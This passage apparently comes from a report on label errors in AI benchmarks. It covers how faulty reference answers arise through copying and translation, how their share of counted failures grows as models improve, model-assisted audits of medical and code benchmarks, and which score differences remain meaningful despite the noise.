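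Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but the share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%, because some revisions affect only the explanation, which isn't scored. Ten of the 19 types of fault in the classification concern explanations, five concern questions and only four concern answers. For uncertain questions, nobody has shown whether the answer is right or wrong.

The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original question or answer was wrong. If both exams covered the same questions and the whole gain came from fixing those faults, about 18% to 33% of questions were affected. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and models suggested some of the repairs, so the revised exam may favour similar models.

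### Copied errors

Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones, and errors can carry over. Land and Bikel traced wrong labels in several benchmarks to the datasets those benchmarks were built from. They judged that 81% of the items their method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

Translation can add errors. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had three raters judge samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a commonsense test. None of the 109 items sampled from a human-translated version of WinoGrande was severely flawed. In a third benchmark, one question's correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version gives the word for the bird. Clumsy wording doesn't always change which answer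 is right, so these results aren't rates of wrong answers.

The share of faulty items varies widely between benchmarks, even after developers have checked a translation. For *Jais 3*, an Arabic language model, the developers reviewed every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. They removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items overall, including 1.0% of the Arabic version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.2% of a medical benchmark.

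### When most of the failures are the benchmark's

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong labels stays the same. Suppose a model is right wherever the label is wrong, and let m be the share of all items on which the label is right and the model is wrong. The share of counted failures that the labels cause is:

C/(C + m)

With 3% of labels wrong, this share grows quickly as the model improves:

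| Model's own errors (m) | Observed score | Failures caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 6% |
| 20% | 77% | 13% |
| 10% | 87% | 23% |
| 3% | 94% | 50% |
| 1% | 96% | 75% |

If 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that reduces its own errors from 3% to 1% sees its counted failures fall only from 6% to 4%. Three quarters of the remaining failures are mistakes in the benchmark.

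*From Small to Large* (2026) audited the official answers to medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked them without seeing the tested models' answers, and a second reviewer, told to defend the official answer, re-examined each objection. The hardest questions were the 107 that all 12 tested models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same alternative answer, and the audit upheld an objection to the official answer in 59. The audit relied on models throughout, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

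Farrag's study gives a clearer example, because running a program can prove that it has a defect. Six models reviewed programs. When asked to explain and fix any fault, they appeared to reject 16.0% of the correct programs. Further tests found defects in 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct, although those programs had already passed a first audit. With the labels corrected, the models had wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs.

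The size of that fall depends on how strictly one defines a defect. Some of the 79 programs fail only at numeric limits, for example when a number is too large for the program to store. If these count as correct, the rate is 8.7%. Farrag also searched mainly among programs that a model had rejected, which favours the models just as correcting only a tagger's mismatches favours the tagger.

### What a noisy benchmark can still measure

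A benchmark with label errors can still distinguish between systems that score far below its ceiling. Correcting the labels can't reverse a lead of more than twice the label error rate. For example, if 3% of labels are wrong, a system that scores 60% would still lead one that scores 40% by at least 14 points after the labels were corrected.

Even SWE-Bench Pro shows real progress by this reasoning. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, they can account for at most 34.1 points of the gain. At least 22.9 points must come from the remaining tasks, where the pass rate must have risen by at least 34.7 percentage points. Some of that rise could still be due to undiscovered faults or to models having seen the repairs in training.

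Correcting labels may also leave the order of systems unchanged. In *From Small to Large*, removing all 125 questions with an upheld objection raised every model's score by two to three points, and the ranking stayed the same except that two tied models were no longer tied. The text-to-SQL rankings changed much more.

Label errors make very small differences between models' scores meaningless. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) estimates the threshold for a collection of Taiwanese exam questions by comparing the official answers across years. They agree 99.91% of the time, so the paper treats differences of less than about 0.1 points as meaningless. The threshold may be higher, because an official answer can be wrong in the same way every year.

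On ImageNet, the limit is well above 0.1 points. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the original labels and still leads by 13.7 on the new ones. But four of the 45 pairs among the ten systems change order, and the original leads in those pairs were 0.3 to 1.6 points. In each, a system trained on ImageNet's labels falls behind one trained on captioned images.
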